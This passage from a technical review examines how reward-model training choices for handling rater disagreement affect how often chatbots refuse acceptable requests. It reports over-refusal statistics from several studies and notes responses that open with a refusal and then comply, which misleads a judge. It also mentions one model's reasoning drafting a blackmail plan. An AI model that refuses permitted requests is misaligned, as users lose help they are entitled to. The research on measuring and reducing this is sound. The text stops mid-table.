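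The risk of irreversible harm is a stronger reason to penalise answers that raters know too little to judge than answers on which informed raters disagree. Waiting makes sense if more information will arrive, such as an expert's opinion on whether an answer contains anything a textbook doesn't. It doesn't help when well-informed people have different values, because they will still disagree next year. Refusing can also cause irreversible harm, since someone who gets no answer about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may mix them.

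A developer could penalise disagreement only on subjects where the worst outcome is severe, with a high *k* for weapons and no penalty for profanity. It would have to choose those subjects before looking at the spread in ratings, because the spread doesn't measure how serious the objections are. It would also need to let raters mark a refusal as harmful, or the penalty would reflect only the risks of answering.

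## Does softening or down-weighting disputed labels reduce refusals?

Developers who want fewer refusals can make objections to an answer count for less when raters disagree about them. They can train on soft labels, require a smaller score margin in disputed comparisons, down-weight or remove disputed items, or shrink the harm penalty where raters' verdicts vary most. Only shrinking the penalty is sure to favour answering, and the other methods can leave the decision unchanged or add refusals.

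Raising the harm weight to 2 in the ten-rater example shows the difference. The answer's average total is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1 and the refusal's is still 0, so the plain mean narrowly favours refusing. With β = 0.05 and equal starting odds, a policy trained on that gap would refuse 88% of the time.

### Soft labels

A hard label records one verdict for each item, usually the majority's. A soft label keeps the share of raters on each side. If *s* is the share who call a response harmful and *P* is the probability of harm that the model predicts, the loss is

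$$-s \ln P - (1-s)\ln(1-P)$$

which is lowest when *P* equals *s*. For the answer, *s* is 0.3, so the total is again −0.1 and the chatbot refuses. Soft labels can't overturn the mean's decision because they reproduce the mean.

The effect of soft labels on refusals depends on the labels they replace. Under the any-objection rule, the answer's total is −1.5. Soft labels raise it to −0.1, so the chatbot still refuses, but by a much smaller margin. Under the majority rule, the total is 0.5 and the chatbot answers, but soft labels lower the total to −0.1 and the chatbot refuses. At a harm weight of 2, replacing majority labels with soft ones can only add refusals, because the mean produces a refusal once more than 25% of raters object, while the majority rule requires more than half. At a weight between 0.5 and 1, the mean is more permissive than the majority rule, so soft labels can only remove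 refusals.

Soft labels also limit how far apart training pushes two scores. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, as in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, the harm comparison in the example has a soft label of 0.65. The loss is then lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. A hard label would treat the refusal as the unanimous winner, so the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

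*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper that applies voting theory to AI, describes soft labels as especially natural when the right label depends on a person's experiences. Developers can calculate them from several raters' verdicts or ask each rater for a probability. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists cheaper sources that use a language model as judge: averaging its answers to a repeated question, asking it for a numerical score, or reading the probabilities it gives to each answer. All three measure the judge's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people would vote, as in Yadav's toxicity test.

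### Smaller margins for disputed comparisons

A margin is an extra gap that training demands between the preferred and rejected responses. If their scores are *r<sub>c</sub>* and *r<sub>r</sub>*, the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin *m* is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r - m)}\right)$$

Meta used this loss for its Llama 2 models, with larger margins for stronger preferences. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, one response is rated 5 and another 2, so the margin is 3. According to the book, Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished.

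Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adapted the margin to disagreement between people. If *v* of *n* judges prefer one response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|v - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A unanimous comparison gets a margin of 1 and an even split gets 0. In the ten-rater example, 6.5 of the ten votes on harm favor refusing, so the margin is 0.3. Training on all ten votes with that margin gives the refusal a lead of 0.72 on harm, compared with 1.08 for a margin of 1 and 0.62 for no margin. If the answer's helpfulness advantage is 0.5 on the same scale and harm has a weight of 2, the refusal's overall lead is 0.94 with the 0.3 margin, 1.67 with a margin of 1 and 0.74 with no margin, so the chatbot refuses in every case.

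Changing the margin never changes which response gets the better harm score in a single comparison. When the two scores are equal, a margin strengthens the effect of each vote equally, so the response with more votes still scores better. A smaller margin can change the overall decision only if the answer's helpfulness falls between the refusal's weighted harm-score leads under the two margins. If a developer previously used no margin, adding even a small one for disputed cases would increase the refusal's lead.

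Padmakumar and colleagues didn't have multiple human votes for each comparison in their training data, so they sampled ten judgments per comparison from the language model Llama-3 70B. They then trained a small reward model on four preference datasets and tested it on 150 comparisons, 25 from each of six datasets. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the average of their estimates served as the target. Training with the sampled judgments raised the correlation between the model's scores and this target from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 comparisons whose prompts allow several good answers. The correlation stayed at 0.80 on the other 44.

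These are small samples, and the correlation fell slightly on two of the six datasets. On HH-RLHF, the dataset with harm comparisons, it was 0.974 with and without the margin, which left almost no room for improvement. Padmakumar and colleagues did not measure refusals. They also caution that synthetic judgments may misrepresent people, and that their method does not settle how to represent minority views fairly.

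Researchers have since looked for better ways to set margins. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) argues that people find it hard to give reliable scores, so it uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. Unlike a vote count, such labels could record how strongly a rater objects.

### Lower weights and removal

A developer can also multiply each item's loss by a weight *v<sub>i</sub>*, which is lower for disputed items:

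$$L = \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i$$

Down-weighting a disputed item would have no effect if the reward model could score every response separately. The weight applies equally to the labels of objectors and non-objectors, so the best-fitting objection rate for the answer would still be 0.3. But real reward models generalise between similar responses, so lowering the item's weight gives similar responses more influence over its score.

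Suppose similar answers provide as much evidence about this answer as one extra label would, and their objection rate is *p*₀. The estimated objection rate is then

$$\hat p = \frac{10v \times 0.3 + p_0}{10v + 1}$$

The table shows the answer's total at a harm weight of 2, both when everyone accepts the similar answers and when everyone calls them harmful.

| Weight of the disputed item | Similar answers all acceptable | Similar answers all harmful |
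|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | −0.50 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.50 | −1.50 |

Removing the disputed answer can turn a narrow refusal into a clear decision to answer or refuse. If the remaining data on lock-picking are locksmiths' tutorials, the chatbot will probably answer. If they are requests for help with burglary, it will refuse more firmly than before, because the removal also discards the judgments of the seven raters who saw no harm.

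Safety projects often remove unclear cases. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps only pairs in which one response is much safer than the other and the safer one passes an absolute threshold, on the grounds that small differences give a weak or misleading signal. *RA-DPO* (2026) uses agreement between raters to select training pairs for a model that detects sexism. Neither filter is designed to reduce over-refusal. A filter for clear contrasts is likely to keep blatantly dangerous requests paired with refusals and leave the chatbot few examples of sensitive requests it should answer.

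When panels are small, filtering by agreement also shifts the recorded rate of harm toward the majority view. Suppose 30% of people object to each of many similar answers, and three raters judge each one. All three will call an answer safe 34% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous items, 7% of the remaining answers carry a harmful label, and the estimated total rises from −0.1 to 0.35. The filter favours answering here only because most people accept these answers. If 70% objected, the filter would raise the share labelled harmful to 93%.

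### Discounting the harm penalty

The most direct method reduces the penalty itself where verdicts vary. One version, for yes-or-no labels with an objection rate *p* and helpfulness *h*, is

$$\text{total} = h - w\,p\,\big[1 - 4\lambda\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where 4*p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the verdicts as a share of its maximum, and λ sets the size of the discount. For the answer, the variance is 84% of its maximum. With λ = 0.5, the penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.35 and the total rises to 0.15, so the chatbot answers. After the same training as before, it would refuse about 5% of the time instead of 88%. Any λ above 0.20 changes the decision.

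The discount can easily be too large. Setting λ = 0.5 raises the share of raters who must object before the chatbot refuses from 25% to 50%. At λ = 1, an answer that half the raters object to receives no penalty, while one that only 10% object to still loses 0.13. The penalty always rises as more raters object only if λ is at most 0.75.

The discount also works only if the spread measures disagreement among raters. If the spread comes from a shortage of data, the discount makes the chatbot most willing to answer when the reward model has the least basis for judging harm. A developer who discounts the harm penalty therefore needs the tests on new raters and unfamiliar text even more than one who adds a penalty for spread, because errors from the added penalty tend towards caution.

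### ENCORE and the entropy of safety rules

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026), by a different team from PluriHarms, down-weights whole safety rules instead of individual items. A reward model scores each response separately on ten rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding discrimination, and the total reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

To set the weights, the researchers had Llama-3 70B rate the responses in about 70,000 comparisons by each rule. They then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

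$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\ln p_k(z), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>*(*z*) is the share of responses that rule *k* rates *z*, and τ, normally 2, controls how much the weights differ. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 2, their weights would be 0.68 and 0.32.

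The method penalises entropy because high-entropy rules were worse at picking the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

Li and colleagues support this with a theorem about learning the weights from comparisons. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if people preferred response A in comparison *i* and −1 if they preferred B. Let *d<sub>ik</sub>* be rule *k*'s score for A minus its score for B, and *G<sub>i</sub>* the weighted sum of those differences. The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss is

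$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_i \frac{z_i\,d_{ik}}{1 + e^{z_i G_i}}$$

If a rule favours the wrong response as often and as strongly as the right one, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel, so a weight that starts near zero stays near zero.

The theorem explains why uninformative rules get little weight, but not why high-entropy rules should. Under the theorem's definition, a rule is maximally entropic if it doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, which is different from having high-entropy ratings. A rule that gives every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 is always right, yet its ratings have the highest entropy possible with two values. Giving every response 1 would produce zero entropy and earn a rule the largest weight, even though it could never separate two responses. The case for ENCORE therefore rests on the correlations, which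 come from only ten rules.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better response higher on the safety part of RewardBench. All four started from the same pretrained reward model.

| Test | Single score | Equal weights | Learned weights | ENCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 80.8% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 91.9% |
| Refusals, dangerous requests | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
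| Refusals, offensive requests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 60.0% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| Safety average | 82.7% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 88.5% |

Only the "should respond" test measures needless refusal. It uses XSTest's safe prompts, and the reward model is correct if it scores an answer above a refusal. On this test, entropy weighting scored two points higher than equal weights, a difference of five prompts out of 250, and slightly lower than learned weights. Almost all of its advantage came from Do Not Answer, where refusing is correct. Splitting the single score into ten affected needless refusals more than entropy weighting did.

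Results were more favourable with another starting model, where ENCORE ranked the answer first on 68.8% of safe prompts, compared with 42% for equal weights. But a single-score model with the same starting point did so on 78%, so in this case splitting the score made needless refusals more common, and entropy weighting recovered only part of the loss. A single-score model that did not start from a pretrained reward model did worst of all the models tested, ranking the refusal first on 86% of safe prompts.

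These results don't show what happens when a developer gives less weight to labels that raters disagree on, because ENCORE's entropy measures how much one language model's ratings vary from response to response. A rule against threats has high entropy if half of all responses contain threats, even when everyone agrees which ones. If 30% of people object to every response and the language model rates them all 0.3, the rule has zero entropy. ENCORE also gives a rule the same weight for every response, so it can't treat a disputed answer differently from one that everyone condemns.

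### Keeping every rating in a study of toxicity

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (AAAI 2026), compares ways of handling disagreement between raters. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The 1,761 prompt–response pairs all concerned gender, and the responses came from a chatbot without safety training. Each pair had about three raters, who gave different ratings on the five-point scale in 85% of cases.

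The researchers then trained seven small models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
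| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. But averaging the ratings, which discards the disagreement, worked almost as well. Both methods seem to have done better than majority voting because they let minority ratings affect the label.

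Keeping every rating also gave more toxicity labels, 5,475 compared with 1,761 under the majority and average rules. Only about 15% of items, or roughly 260, can have been unanimous, and that small number could by itself explain why the unanimous labels did so badly. The majority rule was also weak in this dataset, because three raters with five options will often all choose differently. According to the extended version (2025), the researchers broke such ties at random, and majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

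The study did not measure refusals, so part of the fall in toxicity could have come from models saying less, since a bare refusal contains no insults. If the untrained models had an average toxicity of 0.5 and refusals scored 0, refusing 48% of requests would reproduce the full effect of keeping every rating, and refusing 32% would reproduce that of majority voting. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case, in which DPO with standard ways of selecting preference data raised safety to 100% while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.8%.

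Refusals may not explain most of the result. The rated responses came from an uncensored chatbot, so the training data probably contained few refusals. Models trained on toxicity ratings also scored 0.068 higher on emotional awareness, which flat refusals would be unlikely to produce. Running the trained models on XSTest or OR-Bench would settle the question.

Who supplied the ratings also affected the models' behaviour. Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic by 0.035. Models trained on ratings from liberal and white participants scored almost 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants. In this study, these effects were much smaller than the differences between label rules.

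### Can discounting silence the people who bear the harm?

The main objection to discounting disputed harm is that the raters who object may be the people who would suffer it. Suppose, as before, that three of the ten raters belong to a group the answer might harm, and two of those three object. Most of the other seven see no problem, perhaps because the answer poses no threat to them. Because the raters disagree, the discount cuts the penalty by 42%, so the chatbot gives an answer that most of the raters from that group consider harmful.

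Discounting objections as mistakes requires evidence that they are mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts in which raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. When raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, those who gave different labels overlapped in their highlighted words about as much as those who gave the same label (0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical). They had evidently noticed the same words but judged their severity differently. Models trained on such posts sided with the majority about 70% of the time.

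Defenders of a discount can argue that it preserves more of the minority's view than the majority labels many developers use. When three of ten raters object, majority voting lowers the penalty to zero, while a discount with λ = 0.5 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.35. This argument doesn't favor a discount over the plain mean, which keeps the full 0.6.

A stronger reply is to apply the discount only after checking with the people affected. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) builds a model that predicts which group a text targets and then how its members would rate the text. In the example, 67% of the affected people object. Even with the discount, that rate gives the answer a total of −0.24, so the chatbot refuses. If none of them objected, the penalty would disappear. According to the paper, only some dissent comes from people who are better informed or have more at stake, so not every minority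 objection needs this protection.

The group that content targets may also object to it less than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but they more often missed harm that members recognised in content about Asian people. A chatbot trained on outsiders' ratings could refuse to discuss LGBTQ+ topics that LGBTQ+ raters consider harmless. Giving outsiders' objections less weight would bring the chatbot closer to the group's view on those topics, but would make it miss more of the harm in content about Asian people.

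A developer can also correct for who the raters are and leave disputed items at full weight. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights each rater by the chance that a lottery for a representative panel would select them, and keeps raters from counting more because they labelled more items. If the three objectors came from an under-represented group and got double weight, the objection rate would rise to 46% and the answer's total would fall to −0.42. If they were over-represented and got half weight, the rate would be 18% and the chatbot would answer. This method can add or remove refusals, but it doesn't give an objection less weight because other raters disagree.

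Davani and colleagues warn that adjusting raters' weights to better predict the majority label could marginalise minority views even more than majority voting does. If raters are weighted by how often they agree with the majority, a rater who regularly notices harm that others miss would look unreliable and lose influence on every item, including those where the majority agrees with them.

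## What do training runs that measured over-refusal show?

No published study seems to have trained a chatbot on a reward that predicts disagreement between raters and then reported how often it refused acceptable requests. Ali and colleagues came closest by training on every rater's label, but they report toxicity and emotional awareness rather than refusals. In another of their experiments, training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity more than training on agree-or-disagree ratings did (by 0.242 against 0.198), but they didn't check whether the chatbots also refused more.

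Two 2026 studies measured over-refusal after reinforcement learning. Neither modeled disagreement between people, but both show how the design of a safety reward can affect refusals.

### A safety judge's probability as the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards from a commercial safety judge called Jev. Jev takes a request, a response and a yes-or-no question, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. One question is whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm. Another is whether it refuses, counting lectures and answers to only a sanitised version of the request as refusals.

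The 12,000 training prompts were 40% harmful requests, 30% borderline ones and 30% general instructions. On a harmful prompt, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm. On the others, it was 1 minus the probability of refusal. A refusal therefore received almost the full reward on a harmful prompt and almost none on any other. Even when people disagreed about a request, the reward for refusing it depended on which group the researchers had put it in.

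Lee and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. At each of 300 steps, the chatbot wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. Each response's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward of the eight, and *s* is their standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

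Dividing by *s* lets small differences in probability count as much as large ones. Suppose four of the eight responses to a harmful prompt are refusals with a 1% probability of harm, and the other four are careful, safe answers with a 3% probability. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, but the advantages are about +0.9 and −0.9, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. The chatbot learns to refuse even though the judge rates both kinds of response as safe. If the reward were a yes-or-no verdict, all eight responses would get 1 and the chatbot would learn nothing from the prompt.

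Yes-or-no verdicts did leave more prompts with no effect on training. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical for 92% of harmful prompts with yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 70–75% with probabilities. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining yes-or-no signals were too large, because rewards within a group had a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.06. But dividing by *s* should cancel that difference.

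The study compared six rewards:

- *Probability* is the reward described above.
- *Yes-or-no* gives 1 on a harmful prompt if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- *Second judge if unsure* sends a response to another model, gpt-4o-mini, when Jev's confidence in its verdict is below 93%. The second judge's verdict then sets the reward to 0 or 1.
- *Second judge always* sends every response to a harmful prompt to gpt-4o-mini.
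- *Probability plus helpfulness* adds Jev's helpfulness rating to the reward on borderline and general prompts.
- *WildGuard* replaces Jev with the open safety classifier of that name.

Each reward was used in two training runs with different random seeds, and the yes-or-no and WildGuard rewards were used only with Llama. The tables show the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard's acceptable requests, the share of 300 harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded, and how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original chatbot's on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions. Each cell gives the results for both seeds.

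| Llama, reward | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Successful attacks | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Probability | 25.6% / 15.7% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Yes-or-no | 9.0% / 24.0% | 16.3% / 16.7% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Second judge if unsure | 49.7% / 39.3% | 2.3% / 9.7% | 17.0% / 26.2% |
| Second judge always | 29.7% / 31.5% | 6.0% / 7.7% | 25.3% / 33.1% |
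| Probability plus helpfulness | 42.8% / 22.9% | 1.7% / 3.3% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| WildGuard | 59.1% / 19.6% | 4.0% / 6.3% | 40.3% / 45.2% |

| Qwen, reward | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Successful attacks | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 24.0% | – |
| Probability | 47.8% / 76.9% | 5.3% / 4.7% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| Second judge if unsure | 74.3% / 17.7% | 6.0% / 23.7% | 13.3% / 20.0% |
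| Second judge always | 19.2% / 15.5% | 17.0% / 19.7% | 17.8% / 25.6% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 70.2% / 26.6% | 2.7% / 11.7% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

### Large differences between chatbots and seeds

The same probability reward reduced needless refusals in Llama but greatly increased them in Qwen. Lee and colleagues used a newer version of Jev for Qwen, but the two versions agreed on more than 98% of verdicts in offline tests, so the starting chatbot is a more likely cause. A reward that reduces refusals in one chatbot may not do so in another.

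Two seeds are too few to rank most of the rewards. On Llama, the yes-or-no reward produced fewer refusals than the probability reward with one seed and more with the other. When the second judge handled uncertain cases on Qwen, the refusal rate ended at 74.3% with one seed and 17.7% with the other. With 1,319 prompts, the standard error of each rate is at most 1.4 percentage points, so gaps this large come from training rather than the choice of test prompts. Each run with the probability reward cost about $2 in judge calls, and a typical run took six hours on one GPU, so ten seeds per reward would be practical.

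The results also depend on when training stops. In the second probability run on Llama, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. That run's final refusal rate of 15.7% may be low partly because training stopped at a point when the model was temporarily more willing to comply.

Runs that resisted more attacks usually refused more acceptable requests too. On Qwen, the four runs with attack success of 6% or less refused 48% to 77% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while the other four refused 16% to 27%. The rank correlation between attack success and needless refusal is −0.86 across the Qwen runs and −0.58 across the Llama runs. Much of the training seems to have changed how readily the chatbot refuses in general, instead of teaching it to distinguish harmful requests from acceptable ones.

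Both probability runs on Llama, and one of the runs with the helpfulness rating, avoided this and ended with fewer successful attacks and fewer needless refusals than before training. Rewarding helpfulness improved Llama's answers to ordinary instructions but didn't reliably reduce refusals. One of those runs refused 42.8% of the sensitive requests in OR-Bench-Hard, more than the original model did.

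XSTest alone would not have shown most of the increase in over-refusal. In the first probability run on Qwen, refusals rose only from 8.4% to 10.0% on XSTest's safe prompts, but from 17.9% to 47.8% on OR-Bench-Hard.

### What happened when uncertain cases went to a second judge?

Sending uncertain cases to a second judge, gpt-4o-mini, raised Llama's refusals to 49.7% and 39.3%, without a clear gain in safety over the probability reward. The second judge's strictness may be part of the reason. In a human-labelled sample from separate Llama runs, Jev's judgments were uncertain for 40 responses. The final human labels marked 31 of these as harmless, but gpt-4o-mini flagged 18 of those 31 as harmful. With this judge, a harmless answer in an uncertain case would often get a reward of 0, while a refusal reliably got close to 1.

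However, gpt-4o-mini would make the same mistakes when it judged every response, and those runs refused only about as often as the original Llama. One possible explanation is that the mistakes changed the chatbot less in those runs, because yes-or-no verdicts on every response left 87–88% of harmful prompts with no effect on training, compared with 74–77% when only uncertain cases went to the second judge. A stronger second judge might also help, since gpt-5.6-sol flagged only eight of the 31 harmless responses.

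Under the yes-or-no reward, low refusal rates came with an increase in harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Lee and colleagues counted these responses using an independent classifier, Qwen3Guard. They rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses to harmful prompts in the run that ended with 9.0% refusals, and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other run. They fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability directly, with or without the helpfulness rating, and the decrease was significant in seven of those runs.

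### Jev's probability is not a measure of disagreement

Jev's probabilities of harm are well calibrated, with an average error of about 1.4 percentage points on a public test set, but a calibrated probability can differ from the share of people who would object to a response. Suppose Jev gives ten responses a 30% probability of harm. If everyone calls three of them harmful and nobody objects to the other seven, Jev is perfectly calibrated on these ten, even though people don't disagree about any of them.

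The human labels suggest that Jev's confidence poorly predicts whether people will disagree about a response. Two people judged 200 responses from the end of training, and their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.21). Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard flagged. At least one person called 33% of those 60 harmful, but the two never agreed that a response was harmful. Of the 40 responses that Jev was unsure about, at least one person objected to a similar share, 30%.

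The researchers chose the 60 cases because Qwen3Guard flagged them, so they aren't typical of what Jev passes. When both classifiers rated a response safe, the final human label was almost always safe too. Two people per response are also too few to measure how much raters disagree. The study can show what happens when a reward uses a judge's confidence, but a reward trained on the votes of many raters could behave differently.

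### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, directly targeted needless refusals in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They theorize that these models often decide to refuse as soon as they identify a harmful interpretation of a request, and that the reasoning merely justifies the decision. A model that explored the harmful interpretation further might determine whether the request really supports that interpretation.

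They first tested four existing reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning mostly stayed harmless, and when it did become harmful, the final answer tended to follow. The researchers therefore rewarded harmful reasoning and safe answers together. If *M* is the highest score that a moderation classifier gives a text in any category of harm, the two rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M_{\text{reasoning}},\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M_{\text{answer}}$$

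The cap of 0.3 stops the model from gaining anything by making its reasoning ever more harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general quality score and a GPT-5-mini check for refusals. Half of the training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench.

When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole text, answers quickly became safe, but training then kept pushing the reasoning towards more harm, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. They then skipped texts whose answers were already fully safe, which made the reasoning less harmful instead, because harmful reasoning and harmful answers tend to go together in the starting model. They solved the problem by applying each reward only to its own part of the text, with separate GRPO advantages for reasoning and answer.

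The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured its defence rate against two kinds of automated attack and its compliance rate on acceptable prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, which covers national security and public safety. They averaged the weights of four trained models to reduce variation between runs, and did the same for the alternatives they trained themselves.

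| Reward or model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safe answers only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole text | 0.910 |
| Each reward applied to its own part (SEAR-1.5B) | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model | 0.909 |

The versions in the first three rows used the same starting model and training prompts, so the comparison is fair. About half of the improvement comes from rewarding harmful reasoning, and the rest from applying the rewards separately.

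The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from fewer refusals. It is the quadratic mean of the defence rate *d* and the compliance rate *c*:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

If both models defended against 95% of attacks, a rise from 0.892 to 0.930 would mean that refusals of acceptable prompts fell from 17% to 9%. But if both complied with 90% of acceptable prompts, the same rise would mean that refusals of those prompts didn't change and the share of attacks defended against rose from 88% to 96%. A quadratic mean also favours uneven results. A model that refuses everything scores 0.71, the same as one that gets 71% on both measures.

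This method best suits requests whose intent is unclear, because further reasoning may reveal a harmless interpretation. It helps less when people understand a request the same way but disagree about answering it. Like Lee and colleagues, Kim and Kumar had to label each training prompt harmful or harmless, so a disputed request gets one side's label before training starts. The reasoning can also contain dangerous material, which matters if users can read it. In one of the paper's examples, the model works through a blackmail plan before declining to help.

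### What counts as a refusal?

Refusal rates depend on how a test counts partial answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses one standard for safety and another for over-refusal. Its safety test counts a response as compliant even if it refuses first and then offers generic suggestions, since such a response might still help someone do harm. Its over-refusal test is stricter about what counts as compliance, because vague alternatives don't give the user what they asked for. The stricter judge matched human evaluations of over-refusal most closely. The same response can therefore count as compliance in one test and as a refusal in the other, which is reasonable but makes the two rates hard to compare.

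Automated judges also mislabel answers as refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 218,901 responses from 26 models that a judge had labelled as refusals. A further check, which the researchers tested against human labels, marked 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. People confirmed 89% of a sample of those corrections. Relabelling changed the comparisons much less than the totals. The paper's estimate of the negative effect of safety training fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, and the number of models showing this effect fell from 21 to 19.

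Comparisons can still go wrong if training changes the style of a response. Late in one run with the WildGuard reward, WildGuard confidently passed some responses to harmful prompts that another model classified as harmful. These had risen to about 2% of all responses to harmful prompts, mostly because of responses that opened with a refusal and then supplied what the prompt asked for. If a chatbot did the same on acceptable requests, a judge that relied on the opening would count those answers as refusals.

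### Judges' preferences when people disagree

Language models used to judge which response is better tend to favour compliance. In the work on diverging preferences described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on MultiPref pairs in which one response complied, the other refused and raters disagreed about which was better. All the prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The judge preferred the complying response in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. Among the 50 most divisive WildBench requests, there were 21 that some chatbots answered and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response in all 21.

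Most of the raters may have preferred compliance too, so the 68% figure alone doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report the raters' majority for those pairs. Their stronger evidence is that the judge rarely recognised a dispute. Across MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of pairs where raters agreed on one. It also named a winner in 43% of pairs that most raters called a tie.

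The judge also rated some kinds of refusal above others. In disputed pairs, it chose a refusal that recommended professional help over one that didn't 77% of the time, and a refusal that criticised the user 65% of the time. It chose a refusal that plainly stated the chatbot couldn't comply only 22% of the time. Tuning a chatbot to score well with this judge might make its refusals longer and more moralising, however often it refused.

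Clarifying questions also scored poorly. On ambiguous requests, the judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked what the user meant and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations. In the WildBench sample, responses that asked a clarifying question lost in five of six cases. Some human raters also marked follow-up questions as harmful, so judge scores and human ratings can both discourage models from asking a question instead of refusing.

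A judge's bias depends on the question it is asked. When Lee and colleagues asked gpt-4o-mini only whether a response was harmful, it flagged more than half of the harmless responses in the uncertain group. Asking human raters only about harm also seems to have favoured evasive replies in Anthropic's early data. A developer who trains with a harm-only judge and evaluates with a judge of overall quality could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same refusal.

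Zhang and colleagues recommend removing disputed examples from benchmarks of general ability, so that a chatbot that consistently refuses contested requests doesn't lose points for it. Removing them from a benchmark of over-refusal would discard many of the requests that matter most. It would be better to keep them and record how many people object.

### Plotting refusals against objections

Over-refusal benchmarks usually label every request safe and count every refusal as an error. A refusal that nobody would support then counts the same as one that 45% of people would want. The labels may also not match people's views. When Li and colleagues had a language model write the PluriHarms prompts at set levels of harm, the intended levels had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. Language models also wrote the prompts in OR-Bench and FalseReject.

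A developer could instead have a large panel judge whether each request is acceptable to answer, then plot the chatbot's refusal rate against the share of raters who object. The table is an invented example with 100 requests in each row.

| Raters who object to answering | Chatbot A refuses | Chatbot B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1% |
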